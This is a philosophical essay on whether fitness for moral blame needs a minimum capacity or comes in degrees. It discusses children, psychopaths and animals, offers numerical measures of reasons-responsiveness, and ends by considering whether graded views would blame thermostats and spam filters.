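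Blame is unfair only if it wrongs someone. Cursing a hurricane is pointless, but it does the hurricane no injustice. Unfairness is therefore a good reason not to blame small children, but it cannot fully explain why a hurricane is not a fitting target of blame.

The more serious difficulty is that opportunities can be more or less fair. In *What Is an Excuse?* (2018), the philosopher Erin Kelly treats excuses as considerations of fairness that restrict blame and help determine when compassion should temper it, that is, reduce it without cancelling it. If a seven-year-old had a poor but real chance of understanding why she shouldn't read her sister's diary, fairness seems to call for a little blame rather than none.

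A defender of a minimum capacity for blame might reply that sanctions cannot be made indefinitely small. If even the mildest reproach a parent can give is more blame than a child is fit for, any reproach is excessive. This is a good reason for parents never to reproach a two-year-old, but it sets a minimum only for expressing blame and leaves open whether fitness for blame has one.

### Blame that misfires

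A different argument is that blame is a message, which goes wrong if the recipient could not possibly understand it. In *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, Macnamara reconstructs this argument from work by Watson, David Shoemaker and Stephen Darwall.

1. A morally responsible agent is one who is eligible to be blamed.
2. Blame, in the form of resentment or indignation, is a message addressed to the wrongdoer.
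3. To be eligible as an addressee, an agent must have the capacities needed to take up the message.
4. Taking up blame means sincerely acknowledging fault, typically by feeling guilt and making amends.
5. Doing that requires moral competence, the ability to appreciate moral reasons.
6. So a morally responsible agent must have moral competence.

Premise 2 seems false of private resentment, as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon objected. Macnamara replies that a "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while it is in the garage, and that an emotion can also be a message if its function is to get a recipient to accept its content. She takes a function to be an effect that earlier things of the same kind often had and that helps explain why such things still exist. For example, pumping blood helps explain why there are hearts. Resentment has often made wrongdoers feel guilty and make amends, which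 repaired relationships and held communities together. Those communities taught their members to care about morality, and people who care about morality feel resentment.

The history is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Macnamara cites research in which fearful faces made other people afraid, and acknowledges that she has no similar studies showing that resentful faces produce guilt. She also cites a finding that angry faces cause fear, which is awkward for her account because a frightened wrongdoer may placate his victim without acknowledging any fault.

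Matthew Talbert argues that blame does not always need an addressee who can understand it. He gives the example of prisoners in a Nazi concentration camp who condemned their murderers. Their condemnation still had a point even though it failed to move the executioners, and it seems strange to say that only the remote chance of a last-minute conversion made it appropriate. Talbert thinks blame can be a protest by which victims affirm their own moral standing.

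Macnamara answers that people don't adopt emotions as means to an end, so a protester's aims cannot settle what resentment is for. Resentment can keep its function even when someone has another aim, just as a stapler used to hold a door open still has the function of fastening paper. She also denies that failing to persuade makes blame misfire. J. L. Austin, who studied how speech acts go wrong, gave the example of promising a donkey a carrot. The promise is defective because a donkey cannot be a party to a promise, whether or not it gets the carrot. Watson similarly thinks that psychopaths are unable to listen, whereas camp guards refuse to. Occasionally a Nazi or a Mafioso returns to morality by extending a concern he already has for some people, but on Watson's account a psychopath has no such concern to extend.

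This deals with the camp guards, but the dead are harder for Macnamara. Angela Smith, who also treats blame as protest, points out that people still blame slaveholders from before the American Civil War. The dead cannot take up any message. Macnamara accepts that blaming them is a misfire, but says it seems appropriate because it correctly represents what they did when they were alive and competent. If that is enough to make blame seem appropriate, what matters may be whether the slaveholders could understand the wrong at the time, rather than whether they can receive the message. That would still set a minimum, but it would be based on the wrongdoer's attitude or opportunity rather than on communication.

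Talbert's reply also leaves a minimum capacity in place. Protest must be directed against something, which Smith identifies as a claim implicit in someone's conduct, such as the claim that the victim does not matter, and a hurricane implies no such claim. Talbert thinks that competence with reasons in general is enough for responsibility. On his view, a psychopath who understands that his victim objects, but gives the objection no weight, is a fit target of blame even if he cannot appreciate why it should have weight. If Talbert is right, the threshold is lower than Macnamara's.

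The misfire argument also assumes that an agent either can or cannot take up blame. A six-year-old who is scolded for taunting a classmate may feel bad and say sorry with only a dim idea of what was wrong. She has taken up part of the message. Austin's donkey is a clear case of failure, but it does not help determine whether blaming her misfires.

### Two agents on either side of the line

Any minimum seems to separate agents whose capacities are almost the same. Let the minimum, *m*, be 0.4, and suppose Ann has a capacity of 0.399 and her sister Beth has one of 0.401. Both girls mock a boy for his stammer. On a threshold view, Beth can fittingly be blamed and Ann cannot, although their mother could not tell which of them understood more. It is hard to believe that such a small difference could have this result.

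How damaging this is depends on what happens just above the minimum. If fitness jumps from 0 to 0.4 at the line, Beth merits appreciable blame and Ann none. But a defender of a threshold view can let fitness start from zero at the line. One such rule is

*F*(*c*) = 0 when *c* is below *m*, and *F*(*c*) = (*c* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise.

Beth's fitness for blame is then 0.001/0.6, or about 0.0017, while an agent with a capacity of 0.9 has a fitness of about 0.83. Ann and Beth, who are nearly alike in capacity, are therefore also nearly alike in fitness for blame. The Kantian view cannot treat accountability itself this way, because it holds that accountability is all or nothing, but it can say that Beth's blameworthiness for the act is tiny.

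Even without the jump, defenders of a threshold must explain why differences in capacity below it don't matter. On this rule, raising an agent's capacity from 0.1 to 0.3 has no effect on how fitting it is to blame the agent, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 has a large effect. Fischer and Ravizza's reactivity condition has an advantage here, because the difference between reacting in one scenario and reacting in none is not arbitrary. McKenna's amendment is more plausible about people like Marcia but loses this advantage, since anyone who requires two scenarios must explain why three should not be required.

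### A child's first responsible act

The same puzzle arises within a single life as a person grows up. If newborns are responsible for nothing and adults are responsible for many things, it seems there must be a first act for which each person is responsible. Yet the child who performs it has hardly changed since the day before.

Some hold that agents are responsible for an act only if they are responsible for at least part of the inner condition that produced it. This principle would make a first responsible act impossible. A child who has never been responsible for anything cannot be responsible for her present character, so she would not be responsible for what she does next, or for anything after that. Mele assumes that real children do become responsible, so he rejects the principle. He suggests that a weaker one might be true, on which agents who do not meet this condition lack only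 full-blown responsibility.

Mele's example is Mickey, a nice little boy who has just begun to see himself as an apt target of the reactive attitudes. He does something kind for a playmate, arguably the first act for which he is responsible. Mele compares him with Mike, a little rascal who would have been unkind if manipulators had not replaced his values with a copy of Mickey's while he slept. Mike does the same kind thing, but Mele is strongly disinclined to call him responsible.

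McKenna disagrees about cases of this sort. In his view, neither child controlled the values he started with, so both have them by luck, and each can be "a teeny bit free and responsible" when he acts. Mele replies with the reverse case. If Mickey wakes up with a rascal's values and gleefully does something unkind, blaming him seems unfair. Mickey had already learned from the consequences of some of his behaviour and adjusted it, so he had some control over the values that the manipulators erased, though not yet enough to make him responsible for them.

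The reversed case is persuasive, but it does little to show where the threshold lies. Mickey may escape blame that morning because of what someone did to him in the night, as a drugged adult might. That would excuse him for one act but leave open whether he is the kind of agent who can merit blame. The case shows that two agents with the same present capacities may differ in responsibility because of their histories, so a minimum capacity could at most be a necessary condition.

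McKenna's "teeny bit" is compatible with both graded and threshold views. On a graded view, Mickey has gradually become more responsible since he first recognised a moral reason, and his kind act is special only because it is large enough to notice. On a threshold view in which responsibility doesn't jump at the threshold, the kind act is the first for which he is responsible at all, and he is only very slightly responsible for it.

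### Defending a line

Mele says in a note that there may be a grey area between the acts for which a child has no responsibility and those for which she has some. A threshold theorist can answer the charge of arbitrariness by saying that a boundary can exist even if it is vague, as the boundary between bald and not bald does. This reply removes the need for an exact number, and it makes the puzzle about Ann and Beth much weaker if both are in the grey area. It doesn't explain why the grey area is around 0.4 rather than 0.1, or what to say about children inside it. If they merit a little blame, and more as they develop, the threshold view becomes a graded view within that area.

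John Rawls dealt with a similar problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) when he considered how people can have an equal claim to just treatment if they differ in their capacity for a sense of justice. He appealed to what he called a range property. Points inside a circle lie at different distances from the centre, but all are equally inside it. In the same way, everyone with at least the minimum capacity can have the same standing, however much their capacities differ above that minimum.

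Range properties show that an all-or-nothing status can rest on a capacity that varies by degrees. This explains how Marcia can be as answerable to her friend as anybody else is, even though she merits less blame than someone who simply couldn't be bothered to drive to the airport. But the threshold could be set at many different levels, and someone just below it differs very little from someone just above it. Rawls could set his threshold low because meeting it brings protection. Being open to blame also brings burdens, so a low threshold is less safe here.

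Legal systems often draw lines on continua. A child in England reaches the age of criminal responsibility on his tenth birthday, though his understanding doesn't change overnight. The legal philosopher Michael Moore accepts that the capacity to choose or act otherwise is a matter of degree. He thinks the law attaches a two-way outcome to it, and that saying where "can't" ends and "won't" begins takes some seemingly arbitrary stipulation. Institutions have good reasons to adopt a line, since courts must reach verdicts and people need to know in advance how the law will treat them. But if Moore is right, the line does not correspond to any break in responsibility itself.

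The law's treatment of mental disorder shows how hard it can be to sort people into only two classes, those who can be blamed and those who can't. In the seventeenth century, the English judge Matthew Hale recognised that insanity could be partial but thought partial insanity excused nobody. In Scotland, George Mackenzie argued that if total insanity brings total impunity, a lesser disorder should reduce the punishment in proportion. Scottish juries began convicting such defendants with a recommendation for mercy. In 1867 the judge at Dingwall's trial invited the jury to convict him of culpable homicide instead of murder because of his state of mind. England introduced a defence of diminished responsibility in 1957, for murder only. This history supports degrees of blame, but it doesn't refute threshold views, because the partially insane defendants were above the minimum and the law still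 acquitted people who were fully insane.

Legal tests of insanity also differ in whether they set a minimum capacity above zero. Under the M'Naghten rule of 1843, defendants are insane only if they completely lacked the capacity to tell right from wrong. Excusing them is compatible with a graded view, since they have none of the relevant understanding. The American Model Penal Code excuses anyone who, because of a mental disease or defect, "lacks substantial capacity" to appreciate that the conduct was wrong or to conform to the law. It therefore excuses some people who have a little of the capacity, as a threshold view of blame would.

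Vargas has a principled way of choosing the line, because he can ask which standard would best develop people's sensitivity to moral reasons. But this exposes him to a version of Strawson's complaint. Suppose the most effective standard counted some nine-year-olds as responsible for wrongs they could barely understand, because the expectation helped other children to mature. A child who protested that she hadn't understood would have a fair objection, and the standard's effectiveness wouldn't answer it.

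A threshold for blame would be least arbitrary if something new appeared at a certain level of capacity, as an aircraft lifts off only once it reaches a certain speed. Understanding a demand may be like this if it requires several abilities at once. To understand why she must not bite, a child has to connect the bite with her own choice, realise that it hurt the other child, and recognise that he is entitled to object. If she lacks any of these abilities, she may learn to stop biting, but she has not understood the demand. This would justify a minimum above zero, since a child could have two of the three abilities and not yet be a fit target of blame. However, the minimum would apply to one demand at a time, and a child who understands why she must not bite may need years to understand why she must not betray a secret.

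## Graded views: blame in proportion to capacity

A graded view can easily account for a child who grasps a few moral demands this year and more next year. Nobody has to find the day she becomes open to blame, because she merits a little blame as soon as she has a little of the relevant capacity. Jefferson, who rejected ease of influence as a scale, defends a view of this kind and also justifies blame by its effects.

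### Partly responsible children

Jefferson defines a responsible agent as someone whose moral agency develops or is maintained when other people hold them responsible. Moral agency here means sensitivity to moral reasons and a willingness to act on them. Jefferson and Vargas both justify the practice of blame by its effects, but Vargas gives a separate account of who counts as a responsible agent. The relevant effects are those the practice has on someone over time, not the result of any one rebuke.

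Children are a difficult case for this definition, because it implies that anyone who learns morality by being held responsible is already a responsible agent. Jefferson therefore cannot accept the common view that children are not yet responsible but should be held responsible so that they learn. She replies that children are partly responsible and that adults hold them partly responsible. An adult who tells little Jane off for kicking Jimmy explains more and punishes less than with someone older. The adult may also feel no resentment and only put on a grave face to convey that kicking is serious. As Jane grows up, the explanations get shorter and the resentment becomes real. Jefferson sees a continuum from taking a one-year-old's hand away to fully blaming an adult.

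Adults adjust their moral evaluations to a child's age, according to *Control-based moral responsibility judgments are modulated by the age of the judged*, a preprint based on three online studies with 481 British and American adults. But a gradual practice does not prove that fitness for blame is also gradual. Children move by small steps from playing shop with plastic coins to spending real money, yet the plastic coins never buy anything. A defender of a threshold could say that play-acted blame is likewise never real blame, even if the move from one to the other is gradual.

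The definition also has trouble with someone late in life who has great moral wisdom and some remaining faults but can develop no further. If she does wrong, she seems to escape blame because blame cannot improve her. Jefferson doubts that such a person could exist. If she could have avoided the wrong, she still has some self-control to acquire, and if she fails only when morality demands something extremely hard, she has an excuse. Jefferson could add that blame also maintains moral agency, and that even someone so wise might slip if nobody expected anything of her.

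The example also shows that Jefferson's definition and her scale measure different things. The sage has less to gain than Jane from being held responsible but ranks higher on the scale.

### Dogs and the return of a minimum

Jefferson excludes dogs because nobody expects them to understand why what they did was wrong. People train a dog only to change its behaviour, whereas her account applies to individuals who can in principle be moral agents and understand moral reasons. This requirement need not set a minimum capacity, although it sounds as if it does. A graded view also excludes newborns, and it excludes dogs if they have no understanding of moral reasons at all.

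A one-year-old can in principle become a moral agent, but Jefferson does not blame one-year-olds, because nobody can expect a child so small to have a concept of wrongness. Her condition for blame must therefore concern what the child understands now. Children seem to acquire the concept of wrongness in stages. A toddler may begin with a list of forbidden things, later object when other children do them, and later still understand what is bad about them. If each stage counts for something, blame on Jefferson's view comes in degrees from the first stage onward, and her view excludes a dog only if the dog has not reached that stage.

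Behdadi (2024) argues in *Blame as participant anger* that young children, people with late-stage dementia and nonhuman animals may all take part in responsibility practices, although people commonly exempt them. Behdadi credits children and animals with the competence of a claimant, someone who can make moral demands on others. A dog that snaps at a rough playmate may be making such a demand. It doesn't follow that the dog can answer one, and fitness for blame depends on being able to answer. If the playmate backs off and then plays more gently, it may have answered a small part of the demand, and a graded view then allows a small amount of blame for its rough play.

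Jefferson also needs a firm rule to protect people who are not responsible agents. She discusses severely autistic teenagers who cannot speak and who attack their families under stress. If blaming such a boy made his sisters more considerate, a justification based purely on effects would seem to support blaming him. Jefferson answers that blame is justified only if its target is a responsible agent, however much it benefits other people. She also doubts that the sisters would benefit, because they would learn something false about what their brother can do. For people who are partly responsible, her rule would presumably cap blame, so that an audience's moral education could never justify blaming Jane more than she merits.

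### Skills that other people help to maintain

McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, gives a different reason for thinking that moral capacity comes in degrees. Philosophers often treat a capacity as a standing disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which usually shatters when dropped but occasionally, by chance, doesn't. On this model, a person who can respond to moral reasons usually does so but occasionally fails. McGeer asks why anyone should blame the person for failing. If they failed by chance, they seem to deserve consolation. If they failed out of laziness, the same question arises, because either they could not overcome their laziness or they could and by chance did not.

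McGeer proposes that moral responsiveness is a skill. She takes the idea from Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished skills from habits. Each performance of a habit copies the last one, whereas people keep learning as they exercise a skill. Skills come in degrees, take practice to acquire, and get rusty without it, as a childhood language can. An archer can learn a good deal from where the arrows land, but moral responsiveness, like speaking a language, needs feedback from other people, because people work out its norms together and keep revising them.

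Blame is part of this feedback. In the simplest exchange, one person resents what another has done, the wrongdoer feels remorse and commits to doing better, and the first person forgives her. If the wrongdoer instead becomes indignant and denies that she did wrong, they argue about what the moral reasons were, and at least one of them has something to learn. McGeer calls blame "proleptic" because it helps to produce an ability by treating someone as already having it. On her view, an agent need only be susceptible to these attitudes and experience them as moral address, that is, as a demand made on the agent. A dog that cowers at an angry voice reacts to the anger, but this does not show that it experiences the anger as a demand.

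This condition is easy to meet, since blame need only be able to make the agent sensitive to reasons of the relevant kind, even if she could not respond to the reason when she acted. A seven-year-old who gives away a friend's secret may learn from the friend's anger what a secret is. Yet she can fairly protest that she did not know. McGeer answers by changing the question about desert from whether another act was open to the child at that moment to whether someone with a growing skill deserves the feedback that helps it grow. On this view, telling someone "You could have done otherwise" is mainly a way to encourage them.

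Her question is a good one for moral education, but it doesn't capture what people mean when they say a wrongdoer deserves resentment. A learner driver deserves honest comments on her parking even when she has done nothing wrong. In Strawson's example, a man whose hand is trodden on resents the other person's contempt. He would have no reason to resent a well-meaning person who only needed feedback.

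McGeer and Pettit hold that awareness of an audience's expectations helps to constitute the capacity itself. Critics raise a different objection to this view, that such awareness leads people to act rightly for the wrong reasons. The man who drops his demeaning joke because his colleagues would disapprove may care only about what they think of him, much as the driver in the parking example cared only about the fine.

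Defenders can reply that an audience can affect him in two ways. It can give him an extra reason to keep quiet, or draw his attention to the reason he already had, which is that the joke demeans someone. He will act the same in front of his colleagues either way. Among friends who would laugh, he should still hold back if he has come to see what is wrong with the joke, but he has no reason to if he only wanted to avoid disapproval. His ability to see what is wrong might also fade without practice, so a lapse after ten years in bad company would be much weaker evidence that he only wanted to avoid disapproval than a lapse the same evening.

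### Distance from doing the right thing

To blame agents in proportion to their capacity, people need a way to measure it. Coates and Swenson propose one by comparing two people who break the same promise to go to the airport. Marcia stays on the couch because she is depressed. Thomas knows he ought to go, but one of his favourite films is on television and he doesn't feel like leaving. Both pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, but Thomas seems more blameworthy.

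Their explanation uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Two worlds are close if they differ only in small ways. An extra blade of grass on a lawn is a small difference, but a brief failure of gravity is a large one, even if everything else stays the same. Coates and Swenson hold fixed the kind of process that produced the act and look for the nearest world in which that process leads the agent to act on a sufficient reason. For Thomas, this world is close, since a duller film or a slightly less lazy mood would have been enough. For Marcia, it is far away, since it would take something like a fire or a million-dollar prize to get her up. On their analysis, saying that keeping the promise was harder for Marcia means that this world is farther away for her.

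They give no formula, but reactivity should fall as the distance *d* to the nearest such world grows, and 1/(1 + *d*) is a simple formula that does this. If *d* is 1 for Thomas and 9 for Marcia, his reactivity is 0.5 and hers is 0.1.

Coates and Swenson keep a minimum, because their scale applies only to agents who are already moderately reasons-responsive. Above that minimum, they grade responsibility itself as well as blameworthiness, while Fischer and Ravizza grade only blameworthiness. A defender of a graded view can borrow the scale and drop the separate minimum for reactivity. An agent who would not act on a sufficient reason in any possible world has no finite *d*, and the formula approaches zero as *d* grows without limit. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the agent act on such a reason in at least one scenario then marks the bottom of the scale.

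Receptivity needs its own scale. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a convenience store, and each would have refrained on noticing the security cameras. The nearest world in which they refrain is close for both, yet Alexandra seems less responsible. Coates and Swenson explain this by her receptivity: she may recognise a narrower range of reasons than Davis, and the pattern of those she recognises may make less sense to an outsider. This is plausible, but the example also exposes a fault in the distance measure. A camera gives a robber a selfish reason to stop. The relevant world is the nearest one in which the robber stops for the shopkeeper's sake, and that world may well be farther away for Alexandra.

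A person's past also affects how responsible they are. Some racists cannot see the reasons for treating people equally because they have spent years choosing to think hateful thoughts. If these racists could see those reasons when they began, Coates and Swenson would not reduce their responsibility by much. They do think that a racist in the South before the American Civil War was less responsible than one who has grown up today, though still blameworthy. Measuring only present capacity would not distinguish someone who ruined his own ability to see these reasons from someone whose surroundings never developed it.

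Settled malice causes a worse problem. Suppose Victor despises his friends so deeply that only a complete change of character would have brought him to the airport. The nearest world in which he goes is even farther away than Marcia's, so the distance measure wrongly makes him less responsible than she is. Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, suggests that Coates and Swenson could fix this by comparing two distances. Let *d*₁ be the distance to the nearest world in which the agent chooses to act otherwise, and *d*₂ the distance to the nearest world in which he chooses to act otherwise and does. The degree of control is *d*₁/*d*₂.

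Victor would go if he chose to, so the nearest world where he chooses to go and the nearest where he goes might both be at distance 20, which makes his control 1. Marcia might choose to go in a world at distance 4 but still not get up, and manage it only in a world at distance 16, so her control is 4/16, or 0.25. The ratio ranks them correctly, but it covers only the step from choosing to acting. Depression can also stop someone from choosing, so a full measure would need a second ratio for the step from wanting to choosing.

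### Causes, difficulty and the quality of reasons

Kaiserman holds that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive, in acting, to reasons for or against it, and his own measure of this sensitivity doesn't use distances. Suppose Alan and Betty each eat a slice of cake because they want some. Alan would have left it alone if someone had poisoned it, but Betty has a compulsion and would have eaten it anyway. Following the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, Kaiserman counts the absence of a reason as a possible cause, so the absence of poison is among the causes of Alan's eating the cake but not of Betty's. Causes can also contribute to different degrees, just as one of a book's two authors may have written most of it. On this view, someone is responsible for an act to the extent that reasons, and absences of reasons, contributed to causing it.

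The causal measure works better when an agent has a defect that plays no part in what he does. Suppose Alan also has a compulsion that would have taken over if he had hesitated to eat the cake, but he saw no reason to hesitate. A measure based on what he would have done in other circumstances makes him less responsible for eating it, although he ate it for exactly the reasons an ordinary person would. The causal measure leaves his responsibility unchanged. But it measures only his responsibility for a single act, and the dormant compulsion still matters to how well he responds to reasons in general.

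Dana Nelkin argued in 2016 that blameworthiness depends partly on how difficult the right act is and how much the agent must sacrifice to do it. She thinks that even fine-grained measures of reasons-responsiveness fail to capture difficulty. Suppose two sisters each visit their father in hospital nine weeks out of ten, and would respond to the same reasons in the same circumstances. One enjoys the visits, while the other fights off panic every time. If both stay away one week, the frightened sister merits less blame, even though their patterns of response are the same.

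Hannah Tierney accepts that difficulty matters but thinks responsibility also depends on the quality of people's reasons for acting. Two equally tired clerks might falsify the same record, one to protect a colleague from dismissal and the other out of spite towards a customer. The second seems to deserve more blame, even though honesty was equally hard for both.

Difficulty can affect both blame for a single act and fitness for blame in general, since a person who finds nearly every moral reason hard to act on has less capacity than other people. The quality of an agent's reasons affects only blame for the act. The clerk's spite makes his act worse because he could have acted for a better reason, so it affects how much blame he merits, given that he is a fit target.

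### One hundred moral reasons

A simpler way to measure capacity is to count how often someone recognises moral reasons and how often they act on them. Suppose Tess, a teenager, faces 100 situations, each giving her a sufficient moral reason to do something. She recognises the reason in 90 of them and acts on it in 45.

- Her receptivity is 90/100, or 0.9.
- Her reactivity is 45/90, or 0.5, because she acts on half of the reasons she recognises.
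- The product is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, which is the proportion of all the reasons that she acts on.

Whether Tess is above the minimum depends on whose minimum it is.

| Minimum | What it requires | Does Tess pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Ravizza | Recognising reasons in an understandable pattern, and acting on at least one | Yes, if her 90 cases form a pattern |
| McKenna | The same, but acting on reasons in more than one scenario | Yes, if her 45 cases are varied enough |
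| Brink and Nelkin | Regularly recognising reasons and acting on them | Unclear |
| Strong responsiveness | Recognising and acting on every reason | No |

Brink and Nelkin's answer depends on what "regularly" means. If it means at least half the time, Tess just passes when we count only the reasons she recognises (45 out of 90) and fails when we count all of them (45 out of 100).

Tess's fitness for blame depends heavily on whether we use a graded or a threshold view, even if everyone agrees about what she can do. A graded view could set her fitness equal to the product, 0.45, which makes her a moderately fit target. The threshold rule used earlier, with a minimum of 0.4, gives her a fitness of (0.45 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.08, which makes her barely a target.

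The product also doesn't show how she fails. Colin, who is six, recognises only 50 of the 100 reasons but acts on 45 of them. His receptivity is 0.5 and his reactivity is 0.9, so the product is again 0.45. Both children fail 55 times, but Tess knows better in 45 of her failures and Colin in only five of his. It would be strange to call them equally fit for blame, because Colin usually fails by not seeing that what he does is wrong. A graded view should therefore keep the two numbers separate, and it may have to give receptivity more weight.

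The product also depends on which 100 situations we choose. If we add 100 easy ones, in which Tess always sees what to do and does it, she acts on 145 reasons out of 200 and her product rises to 0.725, although she hasn't changed. Comparisons are fair only if everyone faces the same mixture of easy and hard cases.

The most serious objection is that counting measures what people do, not what they can do. A swindler who recognises all 100 reasons and acts on none has a product of zero, which would make him no fitter for blame than a thermostat. Victor's case raises the same problem, since unwillingness counts as inability on both measures. Counting only cases in which the agent is trying to act well would not help, because a swindler never tries. Offering him a large reward for honesty may reveal only his interest in rewards. A better test would be how he treats the few people he cares about.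 If he notices when his daughter is upset and changes his plans for her sake, he has abilities that he could have used for his victims.

### When the measures disagree

Counting the scenarios in which an agent would act on a sufficient moral reason can rank two agents in the opposite order from measuring the distance to the nearest such scenario, even over the same set of scenarios. Suppose Nora and Omar have each promised to drive a friend to hospital, and each stays at home. Ten other scenarios, at distances 1 to 10 from what actually happened, all contain a sufficient moral reason to go. Nora would have gone only in the scenario at distance 1, where the film she was watching ended a little earlier. She would have stayed at home even in those where her friend is bleeding badly. Omar is afraid of driving in the dark and would have gone only in the six scenarios from distance 5 outwards,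 where his friend is in real danger.

| | Nearest scenario in which the agent goes | Distance measure, 1/(1 + *d*) | Proportion of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Omar | 5 | 0.17 | 0.6 |

Nora is three times as reactive as Omar if we measure by distance, but he is six times as reactive as she is if we measure by proportion. Each ranking is partly right. Nora came closer to keeping this promise, which makes her failure seem worse. But Omar responds better to his friend's needs in general, while Nora's one success depends on when a film ends.

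Coates and Swenson designed their measure to assess responsibility for particular acts, and it suits that purpose. Fitness for blame belongs to an agent rather than an act, so the proportion is a better guide to it. The proportion still needs the same correction as before. If Nora stays at home in nine scenarios because she doesn't care about her friend, her score of 0.1 may reflect her character more than her capacity.

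### Does blame improve children?

Jefferson accepts that people should abandon their practices of blame, where possible, if those practices turn out not to foster moral agency. Her definition goes further, since it implies that children would not be even partly responsible if holding them responsible did nothing for their moral agency.

Some evidence about blame counts against her view. According to Jefferson's draft paper *Working out how blame works* (2026), Brink and Nelkin argued in 2022 that blame often lacks the effects philosophers claim for it. They cited research suggesting that blaming children makes them less likely to accept norms as their own and encourages extrinsic motives instead of moral ones. In 2025 Moody and Nojoumian argued at length that blaming children does not have the effects instrumentalists hope for. A child with an extrinsic motive may behave better without becoming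 more sensitive to moral reasons.

Brink and Nelkin were criticising Miranda Fricker, who thinks the function of blame is to bring the wrongdoer and the person blaming her to a shared moral understanding. Jefferson agrees that such an account fails if blame doesn't regularly have this effect, though occasional exceptions don't refute it. She adds that her own justification depends on blame reinforcing norms, and that no current theory of blame's function is developed enough to show that blame does this.

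An experiment published by the psychologist Jonathan Freedman in 1965 illustrates the worry. An adult told schoolboys that it was wrong to play with an attractive toy robot, and warned some of them that he would be very angry if they did and would have to do something about it. Nearly all the boys left the robot alone while he was out of the room. Some weeks later, a different adult let them play with whatever they liked, and the boys who had heard the warning were more than twice as likely as the others to choose the robot. The warning seems to have given them a reason to obey that no longer applied once the man was gone. But he threatened anger in advance and over a toy, and a friend's resentment after a real injury may work differently.

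Research on parenting suggests that the useful part of a telling-off is pointing out how the child's act affected someone else. The psychologist Martin Hoffman called this induction and distinguished it from discipline that relies on a parent's power, such as threats and punishments. Children whose parents rely on induction tend to show more guilt and concern for others than children whose parents rely on power. Most of these findings are correlations, so they may partly reflect difficult children driving their parents to harsher methods.

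The adult who told Jane off used both kinds of discipline, asking how she would feel and taking away her computer games. If Hoffman is right, the question probably did more for her moral agency than the punishment. This supports Jefferson, who counts explaining as part of holding children responsible, but it is a problem for a defence of blame in particular. An adult can ask the question kindly, with no resentment to give up later, so on any account that treats blame as a kind of anger, what improves Jane isn't blame.

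Studies of children also provide little evidence about adults, who already have moral concerns that resentment can appeal to. Blame may work better the more its recipient understands, though this needs separate evidence. If it does, its benefits would rise with the recipient's fitness for blame.

Findings of this kind can change how people ought to treat children without changing what the children are responsible for. A mother who learns from the research that scolding does not help may decide never again to scold her six-year-old for taunting a classmate, but her daughter still understands exactly as much about taunting as she did the day before. If the daughter is also just as responsible as before, fitness for blame depends on that understanding, and not, as Jefferson's definition implies, on whether the practice of holding children responsible would improve it.

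## Whether a graded view blames every modifiable system a little

The idea that a little capacity merits a little blame is plausible for children but can look ridiculous for machines. Even a thermostat has a trace of flexibility, one of the capacities that seem relevant to blame. If that trace makes it slightly fitting to blame the thermostat, then a person who resents it because the house is cold is only resenting it too much. Most people would say that the person has misunderstood what kind of thing a thermostat is.

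Whether a graded view has this result depends on how its defenders combine flexibility, norm representation and reason sensitivity into a single amount.

### Average, product and minimum

Suppose each capacity has a score from 0 to 1, and a spam filter scores 0.9 for flexibility and 0 for both norm representation and reason sensitivity. (The 0.9 is generous, because correction changes only how a filter sorts mail, but a high score makes the problem easy to see.) Averaging the scores gives 0.3, while multiplying them or taking the lowest gives 0.

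Now suppose that the filter has the other two capacities very slightly and scores 0.05 for each. The average rises to about 0.33, the product is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.00225, and the minimum is 0.05. For comparison, the table also includes a small child who scores 0.3 for all three capacities and an old man who understands moral demands very well but is so set in his ways that correction hardly changes what he does.

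| | Flexibility | Norm representation | Reason sensitivity | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with zeros | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter with a glimmer | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Small child | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.30 |
| Old man | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.081 | 0.10 |

Averaging lets a strong capacity make up for a weak one, as a good mark in history can make up for a bad one in chemistry. Some moral abilities may work this way. A woman with little empathy who thinks carefully about other people may notice their distress as often as a warm but inattentive friend does. But having a wide range of correctable behaviour does not make up for failing to understand what is wrong with any of it. Averaging would make the filter with zeros as fit for blame as the child, and the filter with a glimmer slightly fitter, which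 is a good reason to reject the averaging rule.

Common assumptions about responsibility also count against averaging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, most theorists agree that responsibility requires at least two conditions, one of which is control over what one does. Knowledge is the usual candidate for another. A man who flips a light switch with no way of knowing that it is wired to a bomb has full control over the switch, but nobody would call him half responsible for the explosion.

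Multiplying scores makes sense when one ability can only work on what another delivers, as with Tess, whose product was the proportion of moral reasons she acted on. The three scores here are not proportions of anything, so their product has no such meaning. It is also small simply because multiplying fractions shrinks them, so an agent who scores 0.5 for everything gets only 0.125. Taking the cube root corrects for this. The middling agent then gets 0.5 and the filter with a glimmer gets about 0.13, which no longer looks like a trace.

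Taking the minimum is right when the weakest ability limits what the others can do. A baker with flour for ten loaves and yeast for one can bake only one. Answering a moral demand may be like this, because a person has to know what the demand is, see the reason for it and be able to change. The minimum also depends less on how we count the abilities. If we split reason sensitivity into receptivity and reactivity, and give the filter with a glimmer 0.05 for each, its minimum stays at 0.05, but its average falls from 0.33 to 0.26 and its product falls to about 0.0001, even though the filter hasn't changed.

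The old man is a problem for both the product and the minimum. If he breaks a promise to his daughter that he could have kept, he knows exactly what he has done and why it was wrong. Yet the minimum makes him a third as fit for blame as the small child, and the product gives him less than a tenth of the full score. This happens because both count flexibility as much as the other two capacities. An agent needs some flexibility to act on moral reasons, but reason sensitivity already covers that. Any further flexibility affects how much good a rebuke might do, but has little to do with whether it is fitting.

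If we leave flexibility out, the old man scores at least 0.81 on every rule. The filter with zeros and the thermostat both score 0 on every rule, including the average. The objection about thermostats therefore works only against graded views on which flexibility by itself makes a system somewhat fit for blame.

### Nothing and next to nothing

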